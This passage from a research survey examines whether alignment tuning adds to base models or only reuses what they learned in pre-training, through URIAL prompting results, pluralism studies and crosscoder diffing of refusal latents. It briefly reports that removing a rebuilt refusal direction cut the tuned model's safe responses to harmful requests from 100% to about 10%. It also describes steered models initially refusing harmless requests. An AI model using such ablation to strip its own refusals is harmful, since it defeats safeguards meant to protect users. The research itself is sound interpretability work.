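| Llama-2 7B | Bare headings | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| | Plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| | Retrieved examples | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| | URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| | Official tuned version | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| | Official tuned version | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
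| Llama-2 70B | Bare headings | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| | URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| | Official tuned version | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

With Mistral 7B and Llama-2 70B, the prompted base model scored higher than the official tuned version. With Llama-2 7B, the tuned version scored higher, but nearly all of its lead came from safety. On the other five scores, the tuned model averaged 4.36 and the base model prompted with URIAL averaged 4.34.

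The Mistral result somewhat overstates how well a prompt can match tuning. According to *TuCo* (2025), a paper on measuring what fine-tuning contributes to single answers, Mistral's developers tuned their model only to follow instructions. A prompt with explicit moral guidance was therefore compared with a model that had no separate safety training.

Some answers also differed in their facts. When Lin and colleagues asked whether the Facebook company had changed its name, Mistral with URIAL gave the new name, Meta, while the tuned Mistral said the name had not changed. They suggest that tuning can make a model forget what it learned in pre-training. If they are right, this counts against the claim that tuning changes only style, but not against the claim that the knowledge comes from pre-training.

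### Newer models and follow-up questions

Only 8% of the requests in the test that Lin and colleagues built came from MT-Bench, a standard benchmark of 80 conversations in which the user asks a question and then a follow-up. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used the whole benchmark to compare nine base models prompted with URIAL with their official tuned versions. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows six of the nine pairs.

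| Base model | First answer (URIAL / tuned) | Second answer (URIAL / tuned) | Average (URIAL / tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Llama-2 7B | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
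| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

The tuned version had the higher average score in all nine pairs and the better first answer in seven. The two exceptions, Llama-2 70B and the first Mistral 7B, are models that Lin and colleagues had used. For Llama-3 70B and GPT-4, the average gap is more than two points, so the near-tie that in 2023 looked like a general fact about tuning may be due in large part to the models of that year.

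Most of the loss comes in the second answer. Zhao and colleagues suspected this was because each of URIAL's examples contains a single exchange, so they extended the examples with a follow-up question and answer. For Llama-3.1 8B, this raised the second-answer score from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept the original examples and added three two-exchange ones from another dataset, under a separate heading, the score rose to 6.71, still a point below the tuned model.

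Part of URIAL's success also comes from how tokens are picked. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token, after applying a penalty for repetition. With those settings, the base Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. When Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of randomness in sampling, the base model's score changed a lot, while the tuned model did about equally well at every setting they tried. So the base model's most probable answer was often decent already, and tuning made decent answers dependable under random sampling.

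More examples helped on first answers, but scores levelled off after 10 to 30. Zhao and colleagues did better by trying 100 candidates for a fourth example and keeping the one that gave the highest score, then repeating the search for a fifth and a sixth. This raised Llama-3.1 8B's score on first answers from 6.95 to 7.81, closing about two thirds of the gap to the tuned model's 8.27. But they chose the examples by their effect on MT-Bench itself, and the gains were less consistent on a second benchmark.

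They also altered the examples to find out what the base model takes from them. For Llama-3.1 8B, answers without their questions scored 6.83, almost as high as the full examples at 6.95. Answers from a different kind of task, whose style did not suit the question, lowered the score to 3.73, below the 6.25 that the model got with no examples. These results fit the idea that examples mainly select a format. But when six examples paired good answers with the wrong questions, the score fell to 2.13, because the base model had also picked up the relation between question and answer and imitated the mismatch.

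The paper's most informative comparison uses the same examples for prompting and fine-tuning, which removes the advantage official tuned models get from much larger training sets. On the first answer in a conversation, Mistral did equally well either way with up to 50 examples. Llama-3.1 8B did better with prompting with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. On the second answer, fine-tuning was clearly better for both models, although every training example had only one exchange. Adding more of these examples to the prompt eventually made second answers worse than those of the base model without a prompt.

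With the same amount of data, the effect of changing the weights carried over to a situation that the examples did not contain, but the effect of the prompt did not. An attitude would need to carry over in the same way. However, Zhao and colleagues tested only instruction following, not safety. The prompt they print has examples about renewable energy, a sum and deep-frying a turkey, and none of them is a moral request.

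### One answer with many views

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, examined whether tuning removes opinions or information that the base model would have given, which a quality score doesn't show. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended requests from the LIMA collection. They sampled five answers to each from the base Llama-2 7B, from the same model with the URIAL prompt, and from Llama-2 7B Chat.

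To measure diversity, they reduced each answer to its set of distinct word stems, leaving out very common words. The similarity of two answers with sets A and B is then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of stems they share divided by the number that appear in either. A value of 1 means the same vocabulary and 0 means no overlap. Averaged over all pairs of answers to the same controversial question, the similarity was 0.17 for the base model, 0.23 with URIAL and 0.36 for the chat model. The answers also grew from 37 words to 203 and 412. On the open-ended requests the pattern was the same.

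The chat model's answers are therefore more alike, and Lake and colleagues tested whether this meant losing useful information. For the open-ended requests, they used GPT-4 to rate how much of the information in each base answer a chat answer covered, and how helpful that base answer was. Base answers with information missing from the chat answer were usually of poor quality. Much of the lost diversity was irrelevant text, and a single long chat answer often covered points that the base model spread across several answers.

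Lake and colleagues describe this with two terms from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model has distributional pluralism if its answers, taken together, represent the spread of views in a population. It has Overton pluralism if a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. Suppose people ask a model five times whether a four-day week makes staff more productive. A model with distributional pluralism may answer yes three times and no twice, while one with Overton pluralism gives the case for each side every time. Lake and colleagues use "distributional pluralism" loosely to mean variety between answers, and did not compare that variety with the views of any population.

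The stances changed in the same way. GPT-4 sorted the answers to the controversial questions into yes, no, both and other. The base model mostly took one side but often switched sides between attempts. The chat model answered "both" much more often and was much more consistent over the five attempts. The URIAL prompt also made the base model more consistent.

It is debatable whether this counts as a change of attitude. A base model that answers yes three times and no twice has no settled view for tuning to replace. The chat model's consistent "both" may be a settled refusal to judge, or just a habit of surveying opinions before committing to one. Asking each model for a one-word verdict would help distinguish these, but Lake and colleagues did not. Either way, the change goes beyond tone, because a reader who asks about dinosaurs on the Ark learns something different from "no" than from an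 even-handed account of two positions.

The finding that little of value disappeared also depends on using GPT-4 as the judge of value. GPT-4 is itself a tuned model and may rate long, balanced answers like its own more highly. Human judgments would be a useful check, and *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has since measured Overton pluralism in eight models with a representative sample of 1,208 people in the United States. For some purposes, the lost variety is the valuable part. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier work in which tuned models were far worse than base models at predicting people's opinions when given no examples.

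### Recovering the tuned model's answers

Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model give the chat model's answers by adding more and more help to the prompt. They compared one chat answer with five answers from the prompted base model and recorded the similarity of the closest match. The scores below are for Llama-2 7B on the controversial questions.

| What the base model received | Closest of five answers |
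|---|---|
| The question under a bare heading | 0.11 |
| URIAL | 0.24 |
| URIAL's requests with the chat model's own answers | 0.26 |
| Similar questions with the chat model's answers | 0.27 |
| URIAL's requests with the chat model's answers, and a summary of each answer, including the one to imitate | 0.31 |

Two chat answers to the same question have an average similarity of 0.36, so the last prompt comes fairly close. On the open-ended requests, the base model's answers with this prompt had a similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's, compared with 0.34 between two chat answers. For Mistral on the controversial questions, both figures were 0.35. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuned models "capture but do not extend" the useful, assistant-like part of what a base model can write.

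The comparison favours the base model because it sets the best of five attempts against an average. With the last prompt for Llama-2, the average similarity between the base model's answers and the chat answer was 0.25. Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether two answers express the same opinion. Lake and colleagues removed common words using NLTK, whose standard English list includes "no" and "not", so "this treatment is safe" and "this treatment is not safe" would count as identical. They also had GPT-4 rate 30 pairs from each collection, with 2 points for a match in both content and format. The averages were 1.73 for the open-ended requests and 1.40 for the controversial questions, where differences of opinion matter most.

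The summaries are a bigger problem for conclusions about attitudes. GPT-4 wrote them from the chat model's answers, so they include its verdict on each request. The summary for the torture request, for example, begins with the judgment that revenge through harm is inappropriate, unethical and illegal. Expanding such a summary into an answer shows that a base model can defend the verdict in the right style, but the model did not have to reach that verdict itself.

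### What the prompt supplies

Lake and colleagues argue that a model has a capacity if a prompt can consistently evoke it. That is a sensible rule for abilities, but not for attitudes. A speechwriter who argues for a tax one day and against it the next can argue both sides, but we still don't know which one the speechwriter believes. Similarly, URIAL's success shows that a base model can write as an honest and harmless assistant when the preceding text describes one, but not whether the model itself holds those attitudes.

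The prompt already contains much of the assistant's attitude. Lin and colleagues adapted their system prompt from the one Meta recommended for Llama-2-Chat, which *TuCo* reproduces. Both prompts begin by describing a "helpful, respectful and honest assistant". Lin and colleagues then added a refusal to help with torture. When the base model refuses a harmful request given this prompt, it is following instructions as well as showing what it learned in pre-training.

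The results with simpler prompts suggest that a base model can adopt an assistant's manner without its values. When given examples retrieved for their similarity to the request, Llama-2 7B scored 3.98 for helpfulness, close to the tuned model's 4.10, but only 2.17 for safety, against the tuned model's 5.00. At least with examples chosen this way, the assistant format alone was not enough to make the model refuse harmful requests.

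A few sentences about values in the prompt were enough to raise the base model's safety score. Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2 70B the system prompt and only the renewable-energy example, so that it had no refusal to copy. It scored 4.88 on safety, compared with 1.50 with bare headings. The model had to apply a general description of harm to requests it had not seen in the prompt. This is good evidence that the base model already had what it needs to play a conscientious assistant, and that moral distinctions, like facts and skills, come from pretraining.

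It shows much less about defaults, meaning what a model does when nothing in the prompt assigns it a character. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) says that base models "have not learned basic skills like answering questions". The URIAL results suggest that base models often have this skill but do not use it reliably unless the prompt sets it up. When Lake and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B and its chat version the controversial questions with no examples, the base model scored 2.21 for helpfulness and the chat model 4.78. The safety results are a less clean comparison of defaults, because Lin and colleagues again ran the tuned models with the system prompts recommended for them.

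A base model may not have a single default persona. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), researchers gave base models a conversation between a user and an assistant and ended the text with the user's label. The models then wrote the user's next message without any instruction to do so. The same method produced the next comment in a Reddit thread. A base model can therefore write a harmful request after the user's label and then a refusal after the assistant's.

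A fairer test of attitudes would use opposite prompts. Researchers could write a second version of the URIAL prompt that describes a dishonest assistant and includes three examples of smooth, well-organised lies, then give both versions to base and tuned models. If a base model followed the dishonest version as readily as the honest one, its good behaviour under URIAL would reflect the values in the prompt rather than its own. This is plausible because Llama-3.1 8B readily copied mismatched answers. A tuned model that resisted the dishonest version would have a preference that persists even when the prompt opposes it.

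On a dispositional account, a change in a model's default behavior can be a change of attitude, even if the base model could already write every sentence that expresses that attitude. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) describes instruction tuning as strengthening a model's disposition to do what users ask. Representational accounts would also require examining the model's internal states.

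### Base models that have read chatbots' answers

All these experiments use the base model to show what a model learns from ordinary text. But chatbot answers have filled the web since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and developers may have included them in pre-training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule this out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. It prefers davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as relatively free of chatbot text.

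*Base LLMs refuse too*, a post comparing several base models with their chat versions, reports that the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while the chat models refused 90% and 3%. The 48% is high for models without any alignment tuning, but the post acknowledges that the pre-training data of two of them, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, is less transparent. If a base model read thousands of ChatGPT's refusals in pre-training, it learned to refuse from a model that another company had tuned, and prompting it would recover a character that alignment tuning created.

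Older models give a cleaner comparison. *Base LLMs refuse too* also tests Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public text collection that predates ChatGPT. Given only labels for the user and the assistant, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests. With a sentence describing the assistant's answers as "helpful, detailed, and polite", it refused all of them, although that sentence doesn't mention harm. This seems to conflict with the Llama-2 results, where retrieved examples of helpful answers did little for safety. But *Base LLMs refuse too* calls many of Pythia's refusals "incompetent", so some may be failures to answer rather than moral objections. Still, the 13% suggests that a model can learn to refuse some harmful requests from text written before ChatGPT.

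Some developers have even pre-trained models entirely on chat data. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) trained very small models from scratch on about 1.5 billion tokens of assistant dialogues before fine-tuning them on instructions. The model between those two stages is a base model by the usual definition, since it has learned only to predict text. But all of that text was conversation with an assistant, so getting the model to act like one would not show what a model can learn from the rest of human writing.

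## Does tuning create new internal representations or reuse old ones?

Prompting shows that a base model can write the same text as a tuned model, but not whether the two produce it by the same internal process. Researchers test this by giving both models the same text and comparing their activations, a method called model diffing. If nearly everything in the tuned model comes from pre-training, it should mostly reuse the base model's representations, whereas if tuning adds something, some of the tuned model's representations should have no counterpart in the base model.

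Two recent studies of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model seem to reach opposite conclusions. One found representations that appear to exist only in the tuned model, including several linked to refusal. The other explained refusal by old representations that become active in new places. Much of this disagreement comes from the tools, which can make old concepts look new and vice versa.

### Splitting an activation into latents

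An activation in Gemma 2 2B is a list of 2,304 numbers, and a single number in it rarely means anything by itself. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across the whole list. They also assume that a model can represent many more concepts than it has numbers, because only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find these directions. One common form is

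z = TopK( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here x is the activation. The encoder W_enc computes a score for every latent, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec holds one vector per latent. It multiplies each vector by its latent's score and adds the results to rebuild the activation as x̂. The two b terms are constants. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

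A typical dictionary has 65,536 latents, of which only 100 can be active for any token. This limit tends to make each latent respond to something recognisable, such as Python code. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The dictionary never reconstructs the model's activation exactly, and the part it misses can also affect the model's answers.

### One dictionary for two models

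A separate dictionary for each model would leave researchers to match tens of thousands of latents by hand. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic that they labelled preliminary, proposed training one dictionary on both models at once. Their crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same text and computes a single strength f_j(x) for each latent j. It then rebuilds each activation with vectors specific to that model:

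ĥ_base(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j^base + b_base

ĥ_chat(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j^chat + b_chat.

If a latent is useful only for the tuned model, the crosscoder has no reason to keep a base vector for it, and that vector should shrink towards zero. The relative norm difference compares the lengths of the two vectors:

Δ(j) = ½ · ( 1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖) ).

A latent counts as base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9. Below is an invented example in which each activation has only two numbers.

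| Latent | Base vector | Tuned vector | Δ | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.5 | Shared |
| Possibly illegal request | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 | Chat-only |
| Forum signature | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | Base-only |

Suppose a user asks how to open a lock without its key, and the three latents have strengths of 2, 1.5 and 0. Leaving out the constants, the crosscoder rebuilds the base activation as 2 · (3, 0) + 1.5 · (0, 0) = (6, 0) and the tuned one as 2 · (3, 0) + 1.5 · (0, 2) = (6, 3). The whole difference comes from the second latent, which appears to represent a concept that only the tuned model has. Whether the base model really lacks that concept depends on why the latent's base vector is zero.

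### Most of the apparently new latents were not new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its tuned version, using web pages and chat conversations. The standard version of the crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only. Few of these had a recognisable meaning, so the count is weak evidence that tuning added thousands of concepts.

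They traced the problem to the penalty that keeps a standard crosscoder sparse. Besides the reconstruction errors, training minimises

μ · Σ_j f_j(x) · ( ‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖ ),

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. It can make an old concept look new in two ways.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose the base activation in the lock example is really (6, 0.3), so the base model also responds to a possibly illegal request, but weakly. A base vector for this response would improve the reconstruction only slightly and would add to the penalty, so training may set it to zero. The latent then looks chat-only, although both models have it.

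The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. If a concept has vectors of length 1 in both models and a strength of 4, one shared latent has a penalty of 4 · (1 + 1) = 8. Two separate latents have the same combined penalty, 4 · (1 + 0) + 4 · (0 + 1) = 8, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent, even though it describes the concept accurately.

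To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues used a test called latent scaling. It takes the tuned model's vector for a latent and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_j^base = the β that minimises Σ_i ‖ β · f_j(x_i) · d_j^chat − h_base(x_i) ‖².

They calculate β_j^chat in the same way from the tuned model's activations and take the ratio ν_j = β_j^base / β_j^chat. A ratio near 0 means the latent hardly helps to describe the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. If a concept has the same strength in both models but appears in the base model only 70% of the times the latent fires, the ratio is about 0.7. They repeat the calculation separately on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed, to tell the two problems apart.

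They also trained a version called BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on vector length and keeps only the strongest latents, on average 100 per token. A shared latent takes up one of these places and a split pair takes up two, so splitting now has a disadvantage. The table shows how many latents in each version were labelled as belonging only to the more heavily trained model, and how many of those were spurious (a ratio above 0.6).

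| Models compared | Standard: labelled new | Standard: spurious | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and tuned | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and tuned | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and tuned | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Tuned Gemma 2 2B, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

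The last two rows serve as controls. In the token counts, training on medical text shifted about as many tokens as alignment tuning did. Here, medical training produced no latents that BatchTopK labelled as new, while alignment tuning of the same model family produced 134. The comparison is imprecise because the amounts and kinds of training differ, but the result doesn't fit the idea that alignment tuning changes a model less than teaching it a subject does.

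How many latents tuning added depends on the cut-off, so 134 is not a complete count. If we ignore vector lengths and count every BatchTopK latent with scaling ratios below 0.4, there are 979, compared with 201 for the standard crosscoder.

BatchTopK may also miss new concepts. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK favors it over a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model to counter the preference for shared latents. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a BatchTopK crosscoder found the planted change in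 only five of ten narrowly fine-tuned models.

### What the chat-only latents respond to

The BatchTopK latents were much easier to interpret. Minder and colleagues read texts that activated a latent, guessed its meaning, and tested the guess on sentences they wrote themselves. The table shows some of the results, with activation strengths in brackets. The pair about the Eiffel Tower comes from *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), an account of the same project.

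| The latent responds to | Strong response | Weak or no response |
|---|---|---|
| False statements by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| Personal questions to the model | When were you scared? (57) | When are people scared? (16) |
| Questions that need current information | What is the current gold price? (52) | What determines the current gold price? (0) |
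| Requests for harmful instructions | How to build a bomb? (76) | Why are men so evil? (0) |
| Stereotypes about groups | Why are men so evil? (54) | How to build a bomb? (0) |
| Requests for detail | A detailed recipe for apple cake (82) | A one-sentence recipe for apple cake (0) |

In several of these pairs, the two sentences share most of their words, so the latent does not respond to topic alone. But the researchers chose the sentences to fit their guesses, and a few contrasts are only a limited version of the wording test. A thorough version would put the same false claim in many phrasings, languages and settings.

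The latents concern both the style and the substance of an answer. Some track the length or detail the user wants, or whether the user wants a summary or a rewrite, which fits the idea that tuning teaches a format. Others track whether the user is wrong, whether the model can know the answer, and whether a request is harmful. These matter for what the model should say and whether it should help.

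Several latents for refusal separate different reasons to refuse. One responds to bomb-making but not to remarks about French people, another responds to the remarks but not to bomb-making, and a third responds to both. A fourth becomes active after the model has refused, even if the question was harmless, such as where Paris is. This much internal structure would be surprising if refusal were a stock phrase attached to alarming words.

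Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour by adding their vectors to the tuned model's activations while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful instructions, the model replied that it could not give instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety. With the latent for stereotypes, added at five times the strength, it warned that stereotypes are harmful. Both times, it then described how cheese is made. The latents changed the opening of the answer and the reason the model gave, but did not stop it from helping the user.

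### How much of the tuned behaviour do the latents carry?

To measure the effect over many answers, Minder and colleagues combined the two models. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the tuned model's vectors for a chosen set S of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the tuned model:

h_S(x) = h_base(x) + Σ_{j in S} f_j(x) · d_j^chat.

They then calculated the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token distribution and the tuned model's. If S is empty, the divergence measures how much is lost by using the base activation. The more a set of latents reduces the divergence, the more those latents contribute to the tuned model's behaviour.

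Across 512 conversations, using everything the crosscoder had learned closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% on tokens two through ten of each answer. When 3,176 BatchTopK latents were ranked by relative norm difference and split in half, the half most specific to the tuned model closed 50% of the gap on these early tokens, while the other half closed only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the same ranking did not pick out the more important latents, which confirms that many of its chat-only latents were spurious.

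These percentages cover only differences that have appeared by the middle layer, because the hybrid always uses the tuned model's later layers. The crosscoder also uses the tuned model's activation to calculate each f_j(x), so the added latents bring in information the base model may never have computed. The more specific half contains 1,588 latents, so the 50% is not due to the 134 alone.

About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. When Minder and colleagues replaced the base activation with the tuned one only at these markers, the hybrid came as close to the tuned model as it did with the more specific half of the latents, or slightly closer. Much of what distinguishes the tuned model's answer is therefore present before it writes the first word. This fits the large token shifts at the start of answers and suggests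 that those shifts reflect an earlier assessment of the request.

The crosscoder missed a lot over longer answers. Dumas and colleagues report that its reconstruction closed 60% of the gap, and so did the part it failed to reconstruct. They got better results with a simpler method, subtracting the base activation from the tuned one at every token and training a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, while the part it missed closed only 30%. Even a version with only 2,304 latents, one for each number in the activation, closed 82%.

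A dictionary of differences is therefore better for finding what matters for behaviour, but less useful for determining whether tuning created a representation or reused one. Suppose the base model represents a request as harmful with strength 2 and the tuned model with strength 5. The difference contains the same concept with strength 3, so the dictionary may list it as a change even though both models have it.

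A small experiment by Dumas and colleagues shows how layers from the base and tuned models can work together. They replaced the base model's layers one after another with those of the tuned model. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt manner. When asked who had trained it, it answered that it was ChatGPT by OpenAI. It named Google only after they had replaced layers 20 to 25. They suggest that the tuned layers represented being a chatbot, and the base layers turned this into the chatbot best known from the pre-training text.

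### Old dictionaries fit new models

Other researchers train a dictionary on the base model alone and then apply it to the tuned one. If tuning had created many new concepts, the old dictionary should describe the tuned model badly. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that the old dictionary mostly still works. When they replaced the tuned Mistral 7B's middle-layer activations with versions rebuilt from the base dictionary, the model predicted text almost as well as with a dictionary trained on the tuned model itself. Results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar.

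The first Gemma 2B was an exception, and its tuned weights differed from its base weights by an unusually large amount. The dictionaries also failed on a few tokens with extremely large activations, often the marker at the start of a text. These tokens made up less than 1% of the total, but Kissane and colleagues left them out of most of their tests because the errors spread.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Feature Drift* on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They measured the share of variation in the activations that a base dictionary fails to explain. Switching the base model's input from web text to chat conversations raised this share by about 5%, and switching to the tuned model added another 2–3%. The total loss was about 9% compared with a dictionary trained on the tuned model itself. Most of the loss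 came from the change of text rather than from tuning.

The dictionaries trained on the base Qwen2.5 model fit the tuned model almost as well as the base model. Galichin and colleagues think this is because Qwen's developers had already included many conversations in pre-training. If so, the good fit reflects how assistant-like the base model already was as much as how little tuning changed it.

An obvious explanation for the small loss would be that tuning barely changes the activations, so Galichin and colleagues compared the two models on identical web text. They measured the cosine between the activations, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It was below 0.9 for 13% of tokens in early and late layers and 17% in middle ones. On these tokens they calculated

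IR = (number of latents active in both models) / (number of latents active in either model).

The result was between 0.1 and 0.5, so the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of the 100 latents active in each. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that tuning changes when and how strongly existing latents fire without forming new ones.

This evidence is weaker than it appears because the ratio covers only tokens selected for their differing activations, so some difference in latents was bound to appear. On the same tokens, the dictionary's error was 30–70% as large as the difference between the base and tuned activations. Old latents therefore account for a good part of the change but leave much of it unexplained. Some of the unexplained part is ordinary error, which a dictionary has even on the model it was trained on, but some could be new representations.

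The average loss is also a poor test of whether a dictionary captures rare concepts. If a new latent fired on one token in a thousand, an old dictionary could lack it entirely and still have a low average loss. Latents for refusing would fire rarely, because most conversations contain nothing to refuse.

### The refusal direction

Galichin and colleagues therefore looked at refusal separately, again in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier researchers had found that a single direction in tuned models' activations controls refusal. This direction is the average activation just before the model responds to harmful requests, minus the average for harmless ones. If drift explains refusal, latents from the base dictionary should be enough to build this direction.

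They ranked the base dictionary's latents by how much more strongly each fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the tuned model's activations and once using the base model's. They then took the top k latents from each ranking and combined their vectors to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. The table gives the cosine between each combination and the refusal direction.

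| Number of latents | Chosen from the base model | Chosen from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents were on both lists, so harmful requests activate mostly different old latents in the two models. Those active in the tuned model are closer to the refusal direction.

They also tested the rebuilt directions by removing and adding them. Removing the direction built from the tuned model's 64 latents cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as low as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing the one built from the base model's latents cut it only to about 70%. Adding the direction from the tuned model's latents made the tuned model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the direction from the base model's latents.

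These interventions are the best evidence for drift, because they show that a combination of old latents controls whether the model refuses. But a cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 latents account for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The rest may come from old latents that the ranking left out, concepts missing from the dictionary, or something that tuning created.

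The dictionary is suspect because it was trained on web text, and Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on a base model's activations on chat text could approximate the refusal direction. They also chose latents by how the latents fired rather than how well their vectors matched. Still, a quarter is far more than chance, since 64 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would account for less than 3% on average.

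The comparison between the two models could exaggerate the drift because the tuned model received each request with its usual turn markers, while the base model received plain text and a line break. Minder and colleagues found that many chat-only latents fire on these markers, so some of the 59 latents that appear only on the tuned model's list might reflect the different format instead of a change in the weights. Running the base model with the markers, and the tuned model without them, would show how many.

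### Do the two findings conflict?

The same latent can count as chat-only under one method and drifted under another. Suppose the base model represents danger in news reports with a certain direction, and the tuned model also uses that direction for dangerous requests. An ideal crosscoder would have a shared latent for the news reports and a chat-only latent for the requests, both with the same vector. The chat-only latent would pass the latent-scaling test because the base model does not use the direction for requests. Galichin and colleagues would call the same change drift. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a newly learned latent from an old one that fires in new contexts.

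The crosscoder data contain some direct signs of reuse. The standard crosscoder produced 109 pairs in which a base-only latent and a chat-only latent had almost identical vectors. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mostly on different texts, and in some they almost never fired together. The flawed penalty explains part of this, but the pairs that almost never fired together suggest that the two models represent a concept in the same way and use it in different situations.

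The BatchTopK results make simple reuse less likely. None of the 134 chat-only latents had a vector close to that of any shared or base-only latent, so they do not seem to be single old concepts in a new role, though they could still be mixtures of several. The refusal results also make reuse of a single concept less likely, since the first latent on the tuned model's list had a cosine of only 0.10 with the refusal direction, and it took dozens of latents to control refusals.

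Whether a mixture counts as new is then partly a matter of definition. With 65,536 vectors in a space of 2,304 dimensions, some combination of old vectors will probably match almost any direction, so finding one is weak evidence of reuse. A mixture of a few latents with a clear common theme would be good evidence of reuse, while one that needs hundreds of unrelated latents would be closer to a new representation that the old dictionary can approximate.

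Attempts to find drifted latents directly have had mixed results. Dumas and colleagues applied latent scaling to a base dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and could not interpret the latents it picked out. They suggest that the turn markers may have interfered, the dictionary may have been too small, or the two models may differ too much. Galichin and colleagues found drifted latents for the same model after choosing a behaviour in advance. Drift may therefore be easier to confirm for a known behaviour than to discover without a behaviour in mind.

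The most informative next step would be to add the tuned model's directions to the base model's activations. If adding the vector of a chat-only refusal latent made the base model refuse, then the base model's later layers could already turn this direction into a refusal, and tuning only had to activate it. If the vector had no effect, tuning probably created the direction or its connection to refusing.

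For now, reuse seems to better explain most of what tuning does inside a model. The crosscoders label tens of thousands of latents as shared between the base and tuned models, and dictionaries trained on base models fit tuned models with small losses. This supports the claim that the assistant's abilities come from pre-training. Tuning may still create a small set of new representations. Refusal remains a good candidate because base-model latents explain only a quarter of its direction.

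### Why reuse does not make a change superficial

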